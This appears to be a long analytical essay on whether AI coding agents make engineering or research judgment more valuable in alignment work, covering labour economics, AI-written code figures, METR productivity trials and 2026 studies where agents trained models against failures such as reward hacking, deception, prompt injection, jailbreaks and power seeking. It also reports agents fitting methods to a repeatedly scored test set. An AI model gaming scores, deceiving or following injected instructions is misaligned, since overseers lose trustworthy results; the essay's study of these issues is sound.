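All these models treat implementation as a single task, although it ranges from filling in templates to keeping hundreds of chips in use. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks it removes.

In one economic model of automation, each occupation combines easy and hard tasks, and workers must be able to do every task that machines don't. When machines take over the easy tasks, workers spend more of their time on the hard ones. Fewer people can do the job, so pay rises and employment falls. When machines take over the hard tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls and employment rises.

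Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two kinds of clerk who lost routine work to computers between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost simple bookkeeping and kept problem-solving, such as working out why two sets of accounts did not match. Their pay rose by 39% and their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the calculations that had taken training and kept the counting and stocking. Their pay fell by 13% and their numbers rose by 175%.

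To test the model on 303 American occupations, Autor and Thompson compared official lists of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. They estimated how much expertise each task required from the words in its description, treating rare, field-specific words as a sign of specialised knowledge. Pay tended to rise in occupations that had lost easy tasks and to fall in those that had lost hard ones, while employment moved the other way. *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) puts the rise in wages at 18% for each standard deviation of added expertise. These are correlations over four decades, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have shrunk simply because each clerk could do more and employers needed fewer of them.

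The same essay applies the model to software. Basic coding is easy for senior engineers, so having AI do it leaves them more time for design and difficult problems, and their pay should rise. But writing working code is the most expert work junior engineers do. When AI does it, people who know what they want to build but lack technical training can enter the field, and starting pay should fall.

A similar split could appear in alignment teams. For a research scientist who writes code only to test ideas, implementation is a supporting task, and losing it to agents should make the rest of the job more valuable. A research engineer whose hardest task is writing data scripts is in the inventory clerk's position. But an engineer who keeps large training runs from failing, or who can trace a doubled rate of sycophancy to a formatting bug, may lose only the easy part of the job. The engineering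 skill that remained would become more valuable. Africa's advice to stop funding implementation capacity makes sense only if agents can do both the hard and the easy parts of implementation.

Some junior researchers expect to gain as well. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Sanjana Iyer and a co-author write that AI has removed drudgery from their work as research assistants and made debugging and drawing preliminary conclusions a larger part of it. One of them now analyses the data independently and proposes next steps, hoping to develop research taste sooner. This is consistent with the model, in which adding hard tasks to a job raises its pay just as removing easy ones does. The gain depends on employers letting junior staff take on the harder work.

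Autor and Thompson's model ranks all tasks on a single scale, so anyone who can do a hard task can also do every easier one. This assumption fits alignment research badly. A researcher with excellent judgment about which problems matter may be unable to debug a training run on 512 chips, and the engineer who can debug it may have no research ideas. Since neither skill is simply the easy part of the other, the model can't be used to predict which will gain value.

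### Cheaper experiments and the demand for them

The 100-hour example assumes that researchers want the same experiments as before, only sooner. The main objection to the argument is that people run more experiments when each one takes less work, which may increase the total demand for engineering. John Gustafson made much the same objection to Amdahl's law in 1988, when he argued that people with faster computers take on larger problems instead of solving the same problem in less time.

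Economists ask how strongly demand responds to a lower price. The essay in Imas's newsletter imagines a firm with ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each worker learns to make ten a day and customers still want only ten in total, the firm needs one worker. If the lower price leads customers to want more than a hundred, the firm has to hire. Economists call the second outcome Jevons' paradox. The classic example is the steam engine, which used coal more efficiently and so made coal worth using for far more purposes. By the same reasoning, if agents make implementation eight times faster, people will spend more total hours on it only if researchers want more than eight times as much of it.

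Some evidence suggests that researchers do want more experiments. In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, staff estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. For almost every kind of task, they reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once to try different approaches to the same problem. These are employees' own estimates, and some of the additional work was on conveniences such as interactive dashboards. By 2026, Anthropic had more new ideas, tools and simulations than it could pursue. That suggests a large unmet demand for experiments, but it also makes choosing among them more important.

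Whether running more experiments can restore the value of engineering depends on what the experiments are for. Suppose the team in the example uses its time to take on more projects of the same kind. It would need eight projects instead of one to fill 60 hours with implementation again, and those eight would take 200 hours of judgment. The team would run short of judgment long before engineering became as important as it used to be.

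Suppose the team keeps to one question but runs eight times as many experiments on it, with more models, settings and controls. Implementation takes 60 hours again, and if judgment still takes 25, a quick engineer saves 12 hours, the same as before agents. The project takes as long as it did then, but the answer is much better supported. The added demand for experiments has restored all of engineering's advantage, even if agents are good at implementation.

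This outcome also requires enough compute and somebody who can interpret eight times as many results without spending much more time on them. If the wait grows in proportion to the number of experiments, it rises from 15 hours to 120, and the whole project takes 205. Cutting the wait by 20% would then save 24 hours, twice as much as a quick engineer saves on implementation and almost five times as much as a quick judge saves. Some of that saving could come from judgment about which experiments aren't worth running, and some from engineering more efficient code.

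More experiments may also bring diminishing returns. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but can reach only the lower branches. A second run of the agent picks fewer new apples than the first, because the easy ones have gone. If most additional experiments are of this kind, researchers will stop wanting more well before demand has grown eightfold.

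The developer Laurie Voss expects unlimited demand for software but still concludes that coding will matter less. Voss argues that the costs of writing, reviewing and fixing code are collapsing, which leaves the cost of finding out what people want and defining it precisely (quoted in Willison, 2026). That work has to be done again for each new piece of software, so it grows with the amount of software. Experiments differ because one research question can serve many of them. Testing a single hypothesis about sycophancy on 16 models, with dozens of settings each, can add a lot of engineering and only a little judgment, whereas 16 different hypotheses would each need someone to think them through.

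## How much implementation AI now does

The 100-hour example assumed that agents make implementation eight times faster. AI companies have published figures that appear to support a speedup of that size, but most of these figures measure how much code AI writes, which can grow without saving anyone much time. Researchers who timed people working with and without AI found much smaller gains. These results go out of date quickly, and a later trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

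### The share of code that AI writes

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*). The share rose to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026).

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The forecast was too early for Google and probably for Anthropic's main codebase. In May 2026 Anthropic put AI's share of the code there at more than 80%. Its amended share prospectus, quoted in Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), gives a share of more than 90% for September 2026, a year after the end of Amodei's range.

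*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, lists several similar announcements from other companies, including Microsoft and the payments company Stripe. Their figures are hard to compare because the companies count different things. Some count merged code, meaning code that has entered the shared codebase, usually after a review.

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
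|---|---|---|---|
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code that AI generates and engineers approve | Time spent on instructions, review and repair |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | Code in some projects | The company's other projects |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged into production | Scripts and experimental code |
| Anthropic's leaders, by mid-2026 | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments | Any published method of counting |
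| Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 90% | Contributions to the codebase | How large or useful each contribution is |
| Stripe, 2026 | More than 1,300 a week | Merged changes with no human-written code | The total number of changes |

Even Google's own series mixes different kinds of work. Pichai said in April 2026 that engineers had moved from prompting AI to supervising teams of agents. The percentage rises both when an engineer accepts a suggested line, which saves a few seconds of typing, and when an engineer hands over a whole task, which can save hours.

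Anthropic's production figure leaves out most of the code an alignment researcher writes, since an experiment like the one on sycophancy consists largely of scripts that nobody merges into a product. The leaders' higher figure includes such code. It is only an estimate, but it is consistent with AI writing an even larger share of experimental code than of production code.

The production figure is probably also too low, given the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer since 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of the code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything the typical engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly all the code themselves. Engineers probably don't type more now than they did then. Anthropic says the discrepancy arises because its records miss some of Claude's work and because the code they don't attribute to Claude includes files that other programs generated.

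These percentages don't show how much time people save. Suppose an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, as before, while an agent adds 900 lines of unneeded tests. AI's share is then 90%, but the engineer has saved no time. *Vibe Coding* therefore treats company announcements as evidence of adoption rather than effect. 404 Media reported that in May 2026, a month after Pichai gave the 75% figure, Google employees were sharing memes on an internal message board about how AI was bad at coding and made their jobs harder. The memes don't show how common that view was, but AI could be writing most of the code even if the view is right.

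Anthropic also said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). An engineer who writes a detailed plan and has an agent write all of the code raises the share of AI-written code but presumably still leads the work. The gap between 26% and 90% suggests that people still steer most of the projects for which Claude writes the code.

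### Output, success and speed at Anthropic

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise overstates productivity because it doesn't reflect the quality of the code, and the code's purpose also matters. The company doesn't reward staff for lines of code, so they have no obvious reason to pad their output, but some of the extra code is for work they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup. That work has some value, though probably less per line than the work they used to prioritize.

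The figure in the prospectus is far larger. In the three months to the end of September 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If this were the same measure as the eightfold figure, output would have risen more than fivefold in a single quarter. Part of the difference may come from averaging. The eightfold figure describes a typical engineer, and a few people who run many agents can pull the mean far above the typical level. Anthropic may also have counted different code. In either case, the larger figure is weak evidence of how much faster a given project gets done.

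Company averages can change because a company hires different people. To address this, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time. It found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the tools, because people may adopt a new tool just when they start on work that suits it.

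Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, the AI agents employees used interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, a kind of engineering that barely existed when they wrote the code themselves.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The estimate excluded kinds of projects they wouldn't have worked on without AI, such as extra tools and cleanup. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and earlier research had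 found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

#### Open-ended tasks

Another measure is how often Claude finishes a coding session without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. These tasks include the crashed training jobs.

A Claude model counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked. It can recognise when the user had to step in, but it is much less likely to notice a mistake that the user also missed, such as a grading program that cuts off long answers. The true rate of correct work may therefore be lower than 76%. But the rate of useful work may be higher, because a session that needed one correction counts against the agent even if it saved the engineer a day.

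Agents still fail on a quarter of open-ended tasks, which leaves a lot for engineers to do. They have to notice the failure, decide whether to give the agent better instructions or take over, and sometimes solve a problem the agent couldn't. These leftover tasks are likely to be harder than average, and in that case, under Autor and Thompson's model, the remaining work becomes more expert.

#### The training-speed test

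The clearest comparison between Claude and a person is a test in which each new model speeds up code that trains a small AI system. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result must still pass a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. Eleven months later, Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

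These multiples describe the speed of the finished code, so they don't mean that Claude worked 52 times as fast as a person or that real training runs can become 52 times faster. They do show that an agent can now far exceed what a skilled person achieves in half a day on a demanding engineering task. Making training code efficient takes knowledge of how chips and memory behave, and it was never an easy part of a research engineer's job.

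The task suits an agent unusually well because every attempt gets a score quickly and the correctness checks catch changes that break the program. Anthropic describes the test as a miniature research loop, but the company has already chosen the question and decided what counts as an answer.

### Timing people with and without AI

All of this evidence comes from a company that sells the product it is measuring, and little of it compares people who have AI with similar people who don't. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to make that comparison. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers chose the code editor Cursor Pro or the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to Fortune.

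Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had.

The slowdown result is out of date, since those tools were much weaker than current agents. One participant warned about this at the time in a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, and thought it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. The developer had also kept important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, and had left out large, open-ended ones because they were hard to describe in advance. AI might have helped more with those tasks.

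The trial's other finding, which has held up better, is that experts were wrong about whether AI had sped up or slowed down work they had just done. That is a reason to discount every self-reported speedup, including the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's researchers. It doesn't show how large the discount should be, because it is easier to be wrong about feeling slightly faster than to imagine a fourfold gain where there is none.

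*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), in a survey of earlier research, describes an older and much larger trial than METR's, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Productivity rose by 26% on average, but most of the gain went to junior developers, and senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. The developers in METR's trial were all senior and knew their codebase.

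#### Why METR had to change the design

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the new ones (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

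METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. A growing number of developers refused to do half their work without AI, even for pay. The trial paid $50 an hour, down from $150, which probably discouraged more of them. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

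Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take five hours each by hand and 4.5 hours with AI, and two tasks that take 20 hours each by hand and two hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first eight, the measured saving is 10%. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 80 hours to 40. Because developers leave out tasks like the last two, METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound, but it notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the error.

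METR found several smaller problems. Developers with agents often worked on something else while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. Some used AI to write more tests and documentation, so the finished work differed from what they produced without AI. Some didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers also chose different kinds of work once they had agents, and time saved on a task they would otherwise have skipped may not be worth much.

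The method relied on people being willing to work without AI, and it stopped working as AI became more useful. METR listed several alternatives, including shorter and better-paid experiments, surveys, and giving every participant the same task. It has since tried surveys and giving everyone the same task.

#### Newer measurements

In May 2026 METR published a survey that asked people separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but put the gain in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. The two can differ because people spend some of the time they save on work that matters less. When the same question was asked about different dates, respondents looking back put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

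METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR suspects that they had its earlier finding in mind and lowered their estimates to account for it. If so, knowing how unreliable such estimates are would lower other people's answers too. AI may also help less with the work that METR's staff do.

The newest experiment used a task close to alignment researchers' daily work. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, every participant had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

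This design avoids most of the earlier problems. Participants never have to work without AI and cannot hold back tasks, and METR counted only the time they spent actively working. However, the pilot compares two models, so it does not directly measure how long the task takes without AI.

It can still help test the 100-hour example, in which judgment becomes the more valuable skill once implementation is 2.4 times faster. Fable 5 would reach that threshold on this task if Opus 4.6 made people only 1.33 times as fast as they are without AI, because 1.33 × 1.8 = 2.4. The 2025 trial estimated that returning developers were about 1.2 times as fast with AI, but it was unreliable, used older tools and probably underestimated the speedup. A 2.4-times speedup therefore looks likely for this kind of task, though the calculation combines results from very different people and settings, and a script's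 running time is easier to improve than most things in research.

#### From faster coding to faster progress

METR has also examined whether AI speeds up research at Anthropic as a whole. Its staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data on performance, computing power and staffing, along with surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Growth in computing power didn't account for the acceleration, and they tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

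A doubling is much smaller than the 45-fold rise in code over a partly overlapping period. The two numbers measure different things and start from different dates, but the gap shows that the amount of code is a poor measure of the pace of research. Amdahl's law also predicts such a gap if agents sped up implementation far more than anything else.

The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR reached its conclusion. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

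Tests of what agents can do alone are also nearing the limits of what they can measure. By METR's measure, Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about as often on tasks that take 12 hours. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR's tasks could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

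### Small research code and large shared systems

The first premise, that implementation now takes little effort, is most convincing for small research code, such as a script that builds a dataset, a fine-tuning run on one chip or a test of a model's behaviour. The person who writes this code is often its only user and may throw it away within weeks, so it doesn't matter much if nobody else can follow it. An AI agent can usually run the whole program, see where it crashes and try again without supervision.

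Agents can also get other people's research code to work. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, models reproduce a paper's findings from its original code and data. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. Rerunning a paper's code often means repairing old software and guessing at undocumented settings, which used to take research assistants days.

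No one has shown that agents make producing small research code eight times faster from start to finish. But the argument about judgment needs a much smaller gain, and the METR pilot, the survey and the poll at Anthropic provide some evidence for a gain of two or three times, though each is weak alone. METR's second trial gives some reason for caution, because its new recruits showed a gain of only 4% even though they often worked on smaller and younger projects. That evidence is also weak, because developers held back many of the tasks best suited to AI.

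Implementation is harder to hand to AI in large shared systems. Alignment teams at AI companies depend on code that divides training among hundreds of chips, stores results and runs tests for many colleagues at once. An experienced engineer often already knows which few lines to change, so writing them faster saves little time. A mistake can stop everyone's work, and whoever extends the system later has to understand the existing code. This may be why experienced developers gained least from AI in the earlier trials.

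Even so, agents now do substantial work in such systems. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Google's agents and engineers completed a complicated code migration (moving software to a new language or framework) six times faster than was possible a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Both companies picked these examples themselves, and the four-year estimate is one person's guess about work that nobody would have done by hand, but the examples still show that agents can do some of the harder parts of engineering.

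The quality of AI-written code is harder to establish than the quantity. In late 2025, many people at Anthropic thought Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code. By mid-2026, many considered the two about equal, though staff don't all agree. Anthropic also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change. A test on old changes showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. People had written and approved that code, so the result counts in favour of automated review. The reviewer would have missed the rest, though, and someone with engineering skill would still have had to find them.

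For shared systems, then, engineers can delegate much of the coding to AI, but much less of the responsibility for it. They can hand over a migration or a bug hunt, but they still have to decide how the parts of the system should fit together and whether a change is safe for everyone who depends on it. How quickly agents take over those decisions too will depend on how much companies come to trust automated review.

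The size of the code matters less when a program can check the result. Claude's 52-fold speedup, the 800 fixes and the diagnosis of the crashed training jobs could all be verified by whether the code passed its checks or the errors stopped. Small research code often lacks such a check. If an agent leaves out the marker that opens the user's turn, as happened with the model that seemed twice as sycophantic, the script still runs and produces a number. The agent has built the experiment quickly, but somebody has to find the bug before the result can be trusted.

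## What happened when AI agents did alignment research themselves

When a program can check each result, an agent can try a hundred experiments and keep the best, without knowing in advance which will work. Fast implementation might then replace some research judgment instead of making it more valuable, which would weaken the case for specialising in judgment. Anthropic researchers tested this twice in 2026. Each time they gave agents an alignment problem, a way to score their attempts and several days to work.

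### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Companies train today's chatbots partly by having people judge their answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues warned that people will be poor judges of models whose behavior is too complex for them to evaluate. They proposed studying a smaller version of the problem, in which a weak model replaces the human supervisor and a stronger model replaces the system being supervised. The weak model labels the training examples, making many mistakes, and the stronger model learns from those labels. The stronger model might copy the mistakes, or the labels might lead it to apply what it has already learned.

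In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to agents. The teacher was a model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model saw two chatbot answers to the same prompt and had to say which was better. The team measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

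Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 65% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered a quarter of the gap and scores 0.25. The score is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. They proposed methods, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a server that returned a score. They reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

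The agents had several advantages over the two researchers. They started with working versions of the researchers' methods, could invent new ones, and put in far more time than the 112 hours two people would work in a week at eight hours a day. They could also submit as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they could fit their methods to the test data. The 0.97 figure is therefore probably somewhat inflated.

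In a fairer test, the team applied two of the methods to two new tasks, judging whether mathematics solutions and computer programs were correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Even the coding result was about twice the best human-tuned method's score. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It relied on guesses the strong model made before any training, and those guesses were much poorer for code.

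The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* put the failure in its headline. The result is important, but it comes from a single rough trial. Wen and colleagues tried only one way of reading the model's preferences, making it choose between A and B in a single step, and they suspect this was the problem. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective one, but the technical report describes one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. The trial therefore can't show that the best method would have failed too. It is consistent with the coding result, where a method stopped working once the student's own guesses were poor.

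### How much direction the agents needed

Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight than others. When the team left out these suggestions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. They made slower progress and reached a lower final score, though it was still almost three times the researchers' score.

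More detailed guidance made the agents' research worse. While developing the system, the team tried a fixed workflow in which agents had to propose an idea, plan it, write the code, train the model and analyse the result. Agents that followed it rushed into full training runs on ideas they hadn't tested. Without the workflow, they first designed a quick, small experiment to test the idea's main assumption. The team also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many sounded principled but didn't work, and agents wasted computing time on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after the first bad signs. These observations come from development runs that the team didn't repeat at full scale.

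The agents tested an assumption on a small scale before starting a full run, which took some research judgment as well as the ability to run many experiments. They did well on mid-level tasks, where someone else sets the goal and the worker designs the approach.

People did more in the study than propose research directions, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggests in *Import AI 454* was the only meaningful role they had left. Before the agents started, people chose the problem, picked a pair of models with a large enough gap between them, and spent considerable effort removing patterns that would let a model guess the labels. In the coding task, for example, they included equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty so that a model couldn't score well just by assuming that solutions to hard problems were wrong.

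### Ten alignment failures

In the second study, from August 2026, Chen and colleagues had agents train small open models to behave better. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to two days. In most cases they tried more than 150 methods.

The team measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root, so one poor result lowers the total more than it would lower an ordinary average. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 40%, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. A method that fails to improve the score on one of the benchmarks gets zero.

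| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Contradicts its own beliefs under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
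| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage it doesn't need | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
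| Sycophancy | Gives in to what the user believes | 26% |

These methods transferred better than those in the April study. For each failure, the team kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always improved behaviour in simulated conversations run by the testing tool Petri. However, all ten main results come from models with no more than seven billion parameters.

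Most of the proposals refined published methods. On sycophancy, the agents followed Wei and colleagues' approach almost every time. On power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But the refinements could make a large difference. When the team restricted the agents working on sycophancy to plain fine-tuning, with any training data they could construct, the best method closed only 4.5% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when the agents could also train the model to match a frozen copy of itself. The unrestricted agents reached 26%, and they often began by adjusting the frozen copy's internal activity so that it gave less sycophantic answers. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model.

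#### The comparison with human researchers

The team also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had published on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen's team then implemented the ideas and tested them on the same benchmarks.

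The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both improved every benchmark and preserved the model's general abilities. This is less surprising given that the researchers never saw results for their ideas and couldn't revise them. An untested first attempt can easily fail to improve one of the four benchmarks, and it then scores zero. The agents had about 150 attempts at each failure and reported the best one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores inflates the result, and they don't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

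On deception, the size of the agents' lead over human researchers depends heavily on which methods are compared. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the humans' figure averages all six of their proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at around 70%.

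The central idea of both proposals was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when someone asks plainly. One researcher had therefore found roughly the right approach in a day without running an experiment. The agents' version added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everything. The agents' advantage in this case may have come mostly from testing and revising. A fairer contest would give the human researchers the same benchmarks, agents to do the coding, and two days.

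#### An early version of Opus 4.8

The agents in the main study were much more capable than the models they trained. To see whether a weaker model could improve a stronger one, the team gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to train, one that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The Sonnet agents could write training data but not change the training method. The team used Petri to score the results on all ten failures together.

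In about 60 hours, the agents tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through the full alignment training, closed 72%. The agents' best solution used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own procedure.

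That ratio compares two different jobs. The agents optimized for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. That audit covered ten failures, while Anthropic's training has to prepare a model for everything its users might do. The team also didn't check whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks. Still, this trial used a production-grade model and went much better than the attempt on Sonnet 4 four months earlier.

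### Trying more instead of choosing better

Anthropic concluded from the April study that agents that run experiments very cheaply might "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise take excellent research taste, which people often say AI models lack. Wen and colleagues add that if taste just means picking directions that turn out well, researchers may only need to try enough different directions. An elegant idea can easily do worse than a crude one, and the agents succeeded in many directions that the team had expected to fail.

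An agent could make up for poor research taste by trying many more ideas. Suppose a researcher with good taste has time to try three ideas, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If an agent's ideas each have only a 2% chance of success but it can try 150, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%.

The calculation assumes that somebody can recognise the idea that worked. Suppose 5% of the bad ideas look good, through luck or because the test measures the wrong thing. The agent's 150 attempts then yield three ideas that work and about seven that only seem to. Only 29% of the agent's promising results are therefore real, compared with 83% for the researcher with good taste. Someone who tries many mostly bad ideas needs a much better test than someone who tries fewer, better ones. This is why Anthropic expects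 the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing ideas to designing evaluations that people can trust.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are different. In the April study, the agents needed outside suggestions to avoid all trying the same thing. But in the August study, Chen's team found no real difference between 30 searches that each started from a human researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose for themselves. On jailbreaks, they also tested teams in which each of the five agents got a different human idea. These teams explored more widely at first, but within about 20 methods they were exploring as narrowly as the others, and their final results were no better.

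One possible explanation is that the August agents began by reading a survey of the research literature, which gave them many directions to try. In a test on sycophancy without internet access, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. These were single runs, and repeated runs varied by more than that difference, so it is unclear whether the survey helped. If it did, the agents were relying on human taste, because earlier researchers had spent years finding out which methods were worth publishing. Agents working on a new problem would not have such a literature to start from.

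Chen's team also tested whether more original ideas would help. For two of the failures, sycophancy and power seeking, they let an agent train a model only if another AI model judged its idea surprising enough. On sycophancy, the best benchmark score rose from 23% to 34%, but the method did worse in Petri's conversations. On power seeking, behaviour in the conversations improved greatly, but the agents could not have identified the better method from the score they were optimizing, which stayed at 41%.

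More attempts also brought diminishing returns. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. A follow-up test with Petri, which rates a model's worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), suggests that some of the later gains may not have meant much. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5, and the winning method 2.1. On deception, the winning method did no better than the mid-ranked one. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods for each of these failures, and they can't tell whether the benchmarks had stopped being informative, the small models had reached their limit, or improvement had merely slowed.

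Volume therefore seems to be a fairly good substitute for the part of taste that predicts which method will work on a problem somebody has already defined and can score. Neither study tested whether agents could choose the problem, a kind of judgment that researchers have examined more directly in other work.

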